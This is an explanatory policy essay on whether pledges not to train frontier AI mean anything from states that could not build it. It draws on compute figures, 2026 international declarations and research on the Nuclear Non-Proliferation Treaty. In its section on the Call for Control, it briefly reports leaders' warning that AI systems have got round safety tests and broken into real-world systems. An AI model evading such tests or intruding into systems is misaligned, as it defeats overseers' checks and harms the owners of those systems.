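# Restraint pledges on frontier AI from states that could not build it anyway

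## What a promise is worth from a state that cannot break it

A restraint pledge on frontier AI is a state's commitment not to train, or not to allow on its territory, AI models above an agreed limit. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all such models, and most other governments have no realistic prospect of training one within a few years. An international agreement to limit frontier AI might still seek these governments' signatures. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which more than 180 states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them.

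It looks odd to ask a government to promise not to build frontier AI when it has no advanced chips, no money to buy them and no engineers who have ever run a large training job. The government gives up nothing on the day it signs, and AI development elsewhere continues as before. If the pledge is empty, the diplomats who collect it are wasting their time, and anyone who pays for it is wasting money. Any value it has probably lies in later years, when the state's capabilities may have changed. That value therefore depends largely on how far out of reach frontier training is for the state today, and how long it will stay there.

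### What it takes to train a frontier model

To train a model, a company runs a vast amount of text and other data through it, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step to improve its predictions. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. A recent frontier run takes around 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to finish in a reasonable time.

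Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and energy behind AI, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run took about 246 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip now used as the common unit of AI computing power, which is equivalent to a little over a hundred days on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but these estimates are very uncertain because xAI's public statements about the run were vague.

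Many governments could find half a billion dollars for a final training run, but that run follows a long series of experiments and failed attempts. The final run used less than a quarter of the computing that went into research and development at the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures. Anthropic's spending gives a better idea of the entry price. The company spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses near $9.7 billion, according to press figures collected by Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Research staff are expensive too. In a 2024 study of earlier models, Epoch AI found that they made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost and energy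 only 2 to 6 per cent, so a country with cheap hydropower but no experienced engineers would still lack a much more expensive input.

Very few companies have the chips to build frontier AI. At the end of 2025, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) 0.6 million. These figures cover all uses, including serving customers. The total is about 6.1 million, more than a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the whole world.

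The distribution by country is just as lopsided. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves some 18 per cent for everyone else. The Chinese share is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The position of other countries is less uncertain. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI found that they played only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025.

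### Three groups of non-frontier states

A pledge would mean different things to different non-frontier states. The largest group has no path to the frontier. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, is part of the electronics supply chain because it mines most of the world's cobalt, a battery metal. But most Congolese live without electricity, and the country has neither the chips nor the capital for a large training run. No plausible change of policy would alter that within a few years, so the government would give up almost nothing by making a pledge.

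Other states host the machines without owning them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which covers 47 countries and territories, separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory under foreign ownership. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's companies hold one, and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection by itself gives the government control. Malaysia is a host state where American and Chinese companies have built large data centres, many of them in the southern state of Johor. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located.

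The words "not to allow on its territory" have some content for a host state, because its government can refuse a building permit or a grid connection and may lose an investor by doing so. The government would also have to know what goes on inside the buildings, which is harder. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A government that loses track of servers leaving its ports may also have trouble finding out which models a foreign tenant trains on the remaining servers.

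South Korea is one of a smaller group of states that fund national model programmes. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing groups of domestic companies. Stanford HAI credited the country with five "notable" models in 2025 (a label for models that advance the field, make history or attract many citations), against 50 for the United States and 30 for China. A later tally from the Korean science ministry puts the figures at eight, 59 and 35. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that South Korea's models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. It also describes the gap in funding: the European Union and its members are offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI computing sites, in a year when five American companies may invest more than $700 billion. Classing South Korea as a non-frontier state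 therefore depends on a judgement about the next few years. The Congolese pledge would give up nothing, but a South Korean pledge with a low enough limit would cut into a programme that Seoul is already paying for.

### Why "no near-term prospect" can expire

A state can be far from the frontier but quite near the limit that a restraint pledge would set. A limit in FLOP stays fixed until someone revises it, while the frontier keeps moving. The computing that goes into frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a state that could match the leaders' largest run today would need 125 times as much computing to match them in three years. Most states will fall further behind the frontier.

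Japan shows how quickly a state can come within reach of a past frontier. Noetra, a Japanese venture that builds models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, Brookings reports. If each Rubin chip counts as three H100s, which is a cautious estimate, the cluster could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in about four months. Noetra has other plans for the cluster, and a copy of a 2025 model would no longer be at the frontier by the time the cluster is running, but training one would still break a pledge that set the limit at the 2025 level. Better software also brings past frontiers within reach by reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, which a limit written only in FLOP would not take into account.

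The distribution of chips among countries may also change. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the location of today's chips is a poor guide to where most chips will be in five years. For this reason, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that its country shares "may change dramatically". Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the largest projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe at almost 24 gigawatts in total, more than the 21 gigawatts it expects for all of Europe by 2031, though some of those projects may never go ahead. A rich government could in principle also rent the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI.

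Governments can also change their minds. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. Brookings cites the episode as a reason for middle powers to build some capacity of their own. A state that signed a pledge in 2025 because it was content to buy American AI might have been less content to rely on it a year later.

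### Cheap talk, screening, constraint and additionality

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether promises between states change anything, and four of their terms are useful here.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't bind them to anything, so it may not reveal what they will do. For example, a man selling an old car might assure the buyer that it has never given any trouble.

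*Screening* happens when a treaty attracts states that would have complied anyway, so membership reveals their intentions but doesn't change them. Similarly, a running club that meets at five in the morning attracts people who already liked to run early.

A treaty *constrains* a member if it changes what the member does compared with what it would have done outside the treaty. A smoker might give a friend $500 that she gets back only after six months without a cigarette. If she quits to get the money back, she has constrained herself.

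*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without a payment or promise. If an employer pays staff to cycle to work, the only additional cyclists are the ones who used to drive.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a treaty constrains its members or screens for states that would have complied anyway, because members keep their word in either case. Suppose 100 states sign a restraint pledge and none of them trains a large model in the next 20 years. Compliance is perfect, but if 96 of them would never have tried, the pledge constrained only four. If each signatory received $10 million for joining, the sponsors spent $1 billion to restrain four states, or $250 million per state, although dividing by all 100 compliant states would give $10 million. The number of constrained states is what matters, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to estimate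 it, usually by comparing members with similar states that stayed out or by looking closely at the few members whose circumstances changed.

If a pledge demands nothing of the states that sign it, it may not even screen out those that intend to cheat, since nothing deters them from signing. A state that hopes to have a frontier model one day and a state with no interest in one can both sign today, and their signatures look the same. A refusal is more informative, because a government with no chips that declines to promise not to use them probably sees some value in keeping the option.

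### Four things a costless promise might still do

The pledge could still matter later, or to someone other than the signatory, in at least four ways. Earlier treaties offer a way to test each.

**It binds a later government.** A treaty commits the state, so a cabinet that takes office 15 years later inherits the promise, along with any chips the country has acquired since. That cabinet must keep the promise, break it or formally withdraw, and its domestic opponents can cite the treaty against it. This is an argument for asking early, before a domestic AI industry exists to lobby against signing. A sceptic would reply that a government willing to spend billions on a frontier model will also be willing to withdraw from a treaty. The relevant cases are states whose rulers or prospects changed after they signed.

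**A pledge gives other states legal grounds to inspect or object.** If a state has promised nothing, a training run on its soil is largely its own affair, and other governments can do little more than complain. Once it has signed, they can allege a breach, demand an explanation and, if the agreement allows it, send inspectors. This could matter most in host states, where the pledge might open a foreign company's data centre to outside scrutiny. Sceptics say these rights are worth nothing unless somebody checks and somebody else is prepared to act on the results. The test is therefore whether outsiders have used such rights, and what happened when they did.

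**A pledge can reassure neighbours.** Two rival states may each have the money for a national programme but want one only because they fear the other will start first. If both sign, both can save the money. A sceptic would object that a wary neighbour will count chips and power lines and ignore signatures. Reassurance can hardly matter between states with no path to the frontier, because neither has anything to fear from the other's programme. Evidence of this effect would be a government that held back and whose officials cited a rival's pledge as a reason, preferably in internal papers.

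**A pledge adds weight to a norm.** A norm is a shared expectation about how states in good standing behave. Each new signatory makes refusing to sign look a little more unusual, and if a state later tries to develop frontier AI, banks, suppliers and allies may treat the attempt as disreputable. Sceptics doubt that a hundred signatures from states with nothing to give up will sway the few governments that do have something to give up. Evidence against that doubt would be a state outside the pledge that changed course, or visibly suffered for refusing, because so many others had joined. This is difficult to establish, since governments seldom admit that they gave in to pressure and often say they acted on principle when they acted to save money.

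## What governments outside the AI frontier have signed so far

In 2026 governments without frontier models signed several international texts on AI, including some about the systems they cannot build. None of these texts contains a restraint pledge, but they give some idea of what such governments will sign and who does not join. A simple test of how much each text demands is what a signatory had to do differently after signing.

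### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It is about a page long. The leaders warn that AI systems have recently got round safety tests and broken into real-world systems, and then make three requests, given in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

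1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

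Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the Call at its launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, from Iceland to Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and the Call remains open to more. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Absence does not necessarily mean opposition, since the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

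The three requests mostly call for action by parties other than the signatories. The first is addressed to companies, and nearly all the companies that matter are American or Chinese. Only a government with authority over the developer can make a test mandatory, and no signatory promised to pass a law. The second request, to coordinate standards, does apply to the signatories, but a government could claim to comply by sending the same officials to the same meetings as before. The third comes closest to a limit because it involves a capability threshold, as a restraint pledge would. Under the Call, however, crossing that threshold would lead to a meeting. No signatory promised to forgo training, or to stop a foreign company from training on its territory.

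Some press coverage made the Call sound stronger than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a call for "binding international government oversight", but the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" an institution. In Norway, professor Morten Goodwin said the Call had no real power and other experts called it toothless, according to Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026) for the broadcaster NRK. They are right about the wording. The Call may still be useful because its third request could lead to negotiations on something firmer, but a signatory could ignore those negotiations without breaking its word.

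Signing may have been diplomatically risky. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for every country to halt work on the most dangerous AI capabilities. A government that depends on American models and chips might hesitate to join a list that Washington dislikes. There is no sign so far that Washington has punished any signatory, so this remains a guess.

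Stubb said that people could compete, cooperate or withdraw in the face of AI, and that cooperation was the right choice, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that leaves humans in control. Neither host presented the Call as a first step towards giving anything up. Seven weeks later, Norway agreed with Britain to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, new AI hardware and military uses of AI. The two ministers' statement, published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal rights or obligations, and none of it would amount to a frontier training programme. Norway never promised to do without computing power, so the agreement isn't hypocritical, but it shows that a country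 that co-wrote the Call felt free to seek more of the inputs that a restraint pledge might one day restrict.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree a "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the Call for Control. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Fifteen of the countries that launched the Call for Control in September, including Germany and Singapore, are not on that list. Their absence may have more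 to do with who was in the meeting than with what they thought of the wording.

Unlike the Call for Control, the Paris text also has corporate signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). China and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

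Governments promise more here than they did in September. They commit to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also commit to offer confidential channels through which employees of AI companies and others can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. The promise to publish results requires nothing of a government that tests no models. The whistleblower promise is probably the most demanding for a small state, because someone has to run the channel and protecting the people who use it from dismissal may take a change in the law.

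Other points give governments considerable discretion. The signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards, so a country with no standard has little to enforce. Policymakers only "recognize the need" for clear laws on liability for large-scale harm.

Only one duty applies during a training run, and it falls on developers. They commit to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The text sets no shared risk limits, so there is no agreement on when a developer must stop a run, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as lacking teeth. The clause changes nothing at home for the governments of Sierra Leone or Bahrain, because neither country has a frontier developer.

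Published copies of the Paris Call also differ in their wording and signatories. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's site lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The copies from the Dutch government and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list of signatories but not the Dutch one, which could be a clerical slip. The parties to a treaty would normally need a formal procedure to add a word or drop a member. These differences appeared within about a day, and a later cabinet seems unlikely to feel tightly bound by a text its predecessor signed in this way.

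### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested something more durable on 26 September 2026, when he told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detailed obligations to later agreements. The UN climate convention is the usual model. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common international legal framework for AI in his UN speech.

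Balakrishnan presented the convention as an idea, with no draft to sign, so what it would require of members is unknown. The aims he described suggest something other than a restraint pledge. He wanted testing before deployment, "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Because these measures concern how AI systems behave, a state could accept them and still train models as large as it liked. He also said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models.

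Balakrishnan said that AI might need an international body with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. In most countries, IAEA inspectors check a definite promise that the country made under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency without a comparable promise to check could still write technical standards and compare test results, but it would have much weaker grounds for asking what a data centre in a member state was being used for.

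He also said that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets" or the largest arsenals. The Call for Control makes a milder version of this point when it warns against widening the gap in access to AI. So far, non-frontier governments have raised the question of what they would receive but have not offered to give up training.

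### The military declaration at A Coruña

Most countries have no frontier AI company, but nearly all have armed forces, so an agreement on military AI is a better test of what governments will sign when it applies to their own conduct. A summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced such an agreement on 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

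The signatories accepted 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for the people who operate the systems. They also agreed to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". These commitments are not legally binding and do not take any weapon out of service.

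Even so, many governments held back. Around 60, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text after the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free. A restraint pledge between rivals is supposed to ease that fear, but a non-binding text with no inspections could do little to help.

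Governments seem to sign somewhat more readily when a text is vague or concerns other people's behaviour than when it concerns their own, but the evidence is mixed. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). However, the Call for Control required less of its signatories than the A Coruña principles did and had fewer of them, perhaps because it was new and its hosts had approached only some governments. Several delegates at A Coruña also told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitate, which has little to do with the content of the 20 principles. The fall from 60 signatories to 35 is therefore only suggestive evidence that governments are less willing to sign more demanding texts.

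### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the declarations and ideas discussed so far by founding an organisation by treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its seat in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The founders include ten African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. None of those last six signed the Call for Control at its launch.

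China describes the group's aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. That is too general to show what members get for joining, or whether they accept any limit on what they may build. Membership could bring cheap access to Chinese models and computing power, training for officials, or little more than an annual conference. The benefits and any limits depend on the terms of the founding agreement and how Beijing applies them.

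China would be a surprising sponsor for a general cap on training, since Chinese companies would be among the few affected. Balakrishnan said in New York in September that China had missed the industrial revolution and had "absolutely no intention" of missing this one. Beijing could in theory ask other members for restraint while exempting itself, much as the nuclear powers did in the NPT, but a country like Brazil would be hard to persuade without a generous offer in return.

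The organisation matters for a future restraint pledge even if it asks for no restraint itself. Member governments in Africa and Asia may already have a source of AI assistance that does not depend on any promise about training. Anyone offering access to models or chips in exchange for such a promise would then have to offer more than those governments can get from Shanghai.

### Has any state promised not to build frontier AI?

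A preliminary search in late 2026 found no government that had formally promised not to train frontier models or not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The search could have missed a sentence in a national strategy or bilateral agreement, but it probably would have found a prominent pledge by a head of government.

This is weak evidence about what non-frontier states would do if asked. No government is known to have refused a restraint pledge, because neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call asked for one. The lack of voluntary pledges is slightly stronger evidence. Dozens of countries could announce that they will never train a frontier model without giving anything up. If none has, it is probably because they would gain nothing by it.

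## Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain states that did not want the bomb?

No government has promised not to train a frontier AI model, so nobody can study how well that promise holds. But nearly every country has promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that record goes back decades. Most of these countries gave up about as little as the Democratic Republic of the Congo would by promising not to train a frontier model. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but scholars disagree about how many others would have built them without the treaty.

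### The promise and who made it

Ireland and other countries began calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union started drafting one only in the mid-1960s (Gibbons 2021). The treaty has two classes of member. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join as nuclear-weapon states if they promised not to help anyone else get the bomb. Every other member joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promised never to seek nuclear weapons or outside help in developing them. These states also promised to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and it lets a member leave on three months' notice if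 that member decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries with something to give up tended to take longer to join. West Germany and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. South Africa joined in 1991, after taking apart the six bombs it had built in secret. France and China followed in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

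The treaty has 191 parties, 186 of them non-nuclear-weapon states. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, never joined.

### How few countries ever tried

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told a news conference that he could see a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Bressler (2021), in *Has the nuclear nonproliferation treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?*, starts from that fear and the puzzle of why it did not come true. Four countries had the bomb when Kennedy spoke and only five more have it now, although dozens have the money and skill to build one.

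The gap between the forecast and the outcome is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected ten nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 if there was no agreement to end testing, according to Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*. Washington, Moscow and London signed a partial test ban that August, five years before the NPT existed. The forecast may also have been wrong from the start, if it assumed that most countries able to build a bomb would want one.

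The best count of the states that did want the bomb is Bleek (2017), *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, which covers the whole nuclear age. It finds that 31 countries are known to have at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Another summary of the same paper gives 16 launches, a difference that depends on how a single case is read.

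Bleek's figures cover all countries, including the five recognised nuclear powers and the three that never joined the treaty. Excluding those eight, at most 23 countries explored a bomb programme and at most nine launched one. At least 163 of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear members, or nearly nine in ten, therefore have no known history of even exploring a programme. Some of the 23 had lost interest before they joined.

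These figures make the treaty's near-perfect compliance much less impressive, but they do not show that the treaty had no effect on the 163, because they come from a world with the treaty. A government that never looked into building a bomb may have had no use for one or felt safe because its neighbours had also promised not to build one.

### The case that the treaty only screens

Richard Betts, an American scholar of security policy, argued that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation rather than a cause, because governments sign it after deciding for their own reasons that they don't want nuclear weapons.

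Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that those reasons may lie in how leaders hope to stay in power. Leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid a weapons programme that would drive both away, while leaders of closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) looks at leaders' ideas of their own nation and concludes that very few have the mixture of fear and pride that makes a bomb attractive. If either is right, the treaty explains little, because the states that held back already had their reasons before they signed it.

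*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) makes the same argument about treaties in general. It points out that states may keep their treaties mostly because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

Earlier research had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were more likely to comply with it afterwards. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) repeated the analysis, accounting for the conditions that had led countries to accept the rule, and most of the apparent effect of accepting it disappeared.

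Sceptics of the NPT also point out that it has no means of enforcement, and Iraq supports their argument. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty and under IAEA safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. Iraq's promise neither reflected its intentions nor stopped the programme, which ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

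Bressler accepts that the treaty failed in Iraq but thinks it has probably restrained other countries. After Iraq, the IAEA began checking for hidden facilities as well as declared ones. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and 133 countries had adopted it by the time of Bressler's 2021 essay. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test, presumably to keep inspectors away while it finished the work. The improved system still missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

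Inspections can also deter countries from starting a weapons programme. But a programme that was never started leaves no trace for historians to find, whether the government was deterred or was never interested.

### Why the statistics are so difficult

Researchers have tried to address this problem by comparing members with non-members across many countries and years, but the data are poor. Governments hide weapons programmes, so their start and end dates are often guesses. There have also been so few programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

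The main obstacle is that states choose whether to join the treaty, and better records would not change that. An ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty and count the bombs. The next best would assign membership by lottery, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. Neither is possible. Bressler's companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", meaning one that no analysis of the available data can answer.

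To show why, the essay describes three types of state that might all be members.

- **The uninterested state** never wanted nuclear weapons. It joins gladly, because joining gets it access to nuclear technology and spares it the disapproval of others. It would have stayed without a bomb in any case.
- **The deterred state** was planning to pursue a weapon. Allies lean on it, it wants the technology, and it is afraid of becoming an outcast, so it joins reluctantly. Once it is inside, inspections and the threat of sanctions or force keep it from going ahead.
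- **The regretful state** joined under one set of leaders and later came under another set who would like a bomb. They could withdraw, but throwing out the inspectors would advertise their plans to the countries most likely to stop them.

Deterred, regretful and uninterested states all appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons. Asking their governments would not help, since deterred and regretful ones have good reason to claim to be uninterested. Some uninterested governments are also suspected for years of wanting the bomb. The treaty constrained the deterred and regretful states but only screened the uninterested ones, which would have gone without the bomb anyway, so an estimate of its effect depends on how many states there are of each kind.

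### Comparing members with their nearest lookalikes

The most careful attempt to deal with this problem is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which covers 1970 to 2000. They first reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies. Six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. With so few weapons programmes to study, a null result may only mean that the sample was too small. The six favourable results are no more conclusive, because members would seldom pursue weapons even if the treaty had only attracted states that did not want them.

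Fuhrmann and Lupu try to separate the treaty's effect on a country from what the country wanted beforehand. For each country in each year, they estimate the probability that it would ratify the treaty. They could not observe a country's attitude to nuclear weapons, so they use this probability, together with other characteristics of the country, as a proxy.

They then paired country-years that looked very similar in the model, except that one country was inside the treaty and the other was not. For example, two countries in 1980 might each have had an estimated 60 per cent chance of having ratified, and been alike in the other respects the model covers, though only one had ratified. If the country outside the treaty was more likely to be pursuing a weapon, a difference in general attitudes could not easily explain it, because the model's estimate of those attitudes was the same for both.

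In the matched sample, a country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Members were also less likely to acquire a weapon. Bressler calls these results the most credible statistical answer so far.

It could still be wrong, because the model can match countries only on what researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb try to hide it. Suppose two countries look identical on paper, but one stays out of the treaty because its leaders secretly want to keep the option of building a bomb. The model would then wrongly attribute the effect of that hidden intention to the treaty.

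A hypothetical example shows how much screening alone could explain. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and every government that wants a bomb pursues one whether or not it is a member. If one in 15 of the similar governments outside the treaty secretly wants a bomb, and one in 88 of those inside does, researchers would find pursuit rates of about 6.7 and 1.1 per cent, almost exactly the published figures.

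Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem and found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result. The treaty therefore probably had some effect, though a weaker hidden factor could still have inflated the gap. The bias might also run the other way, because a government that joins as cover for a secret programme raises the rate of pursuit among members and makes the treaty look less effective than it is. The study is good evidence that membership restrained some states, but much weaker evidence of how many.

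### What several promises can reveal together

If the sceptics are right that the treaty only sorts states by what they already wanted, knowing which states joined might still be useful. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, argues that it is, provided that there are several agreements to compare. A single treaty only divides states into those that joined and those that did not. If there were three agreements on the same subject, each more demanding than the last, a lukewarm government would join only the first, a keener one would join the first two, and only the most committed would join all three.

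NPT members have a graded choice of this kind over safeguards agreements. Some have no agreement. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which removes most of the reporting and inspectors' access. Others accept full safeguards, and the most willing add the Additional Protocol. Kaplow counts seven possible combinations, each used by at least one member.

He scored each state's support for non-proliferation by combining its memberships in non-proliferation agreements. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those with high scores were less likely to suffer economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. He suggests that other governments expect a state with a good record to respond to diplomacy, and think its bomb would be less dangerous. This is evidence against the usual assumption that breaking a treaty brings worse punishment than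 the same conduct outside it.

If a long list of memberships earns leniency, a government with bad intentions has a reason to collect them. Kaplow's answer depends on each agreement being burdensome enough to join that insincere governments drop out along the way. Inspectors with wide access are a real burden to a country with something to hide. But for a country without a reactor or any nuclear material, even the strictest agreement is little more than paperwork, so its signature on all of them reveals hardly anything that its lack of reactors doesn't already show.

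The treaty gives members 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but on average they took nearly ten years. Only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995, though the share reached 87 per cent by 2010. Other governments probably cared little about missing agreements in countries that had nothing to inspect. For a long time, then, nobody checked the promises of many states that did not want the bomb, so it is hard to credit safeguards with restraining them.

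AI agreements could be graded similarly, from a bare pledge to a register of chips to inspections of data centres. Kaplow's argument implies that the register and inspections would supply most of the information, but only about countries with data centres worth inspecting.

### How much of the work did the superpowers do?

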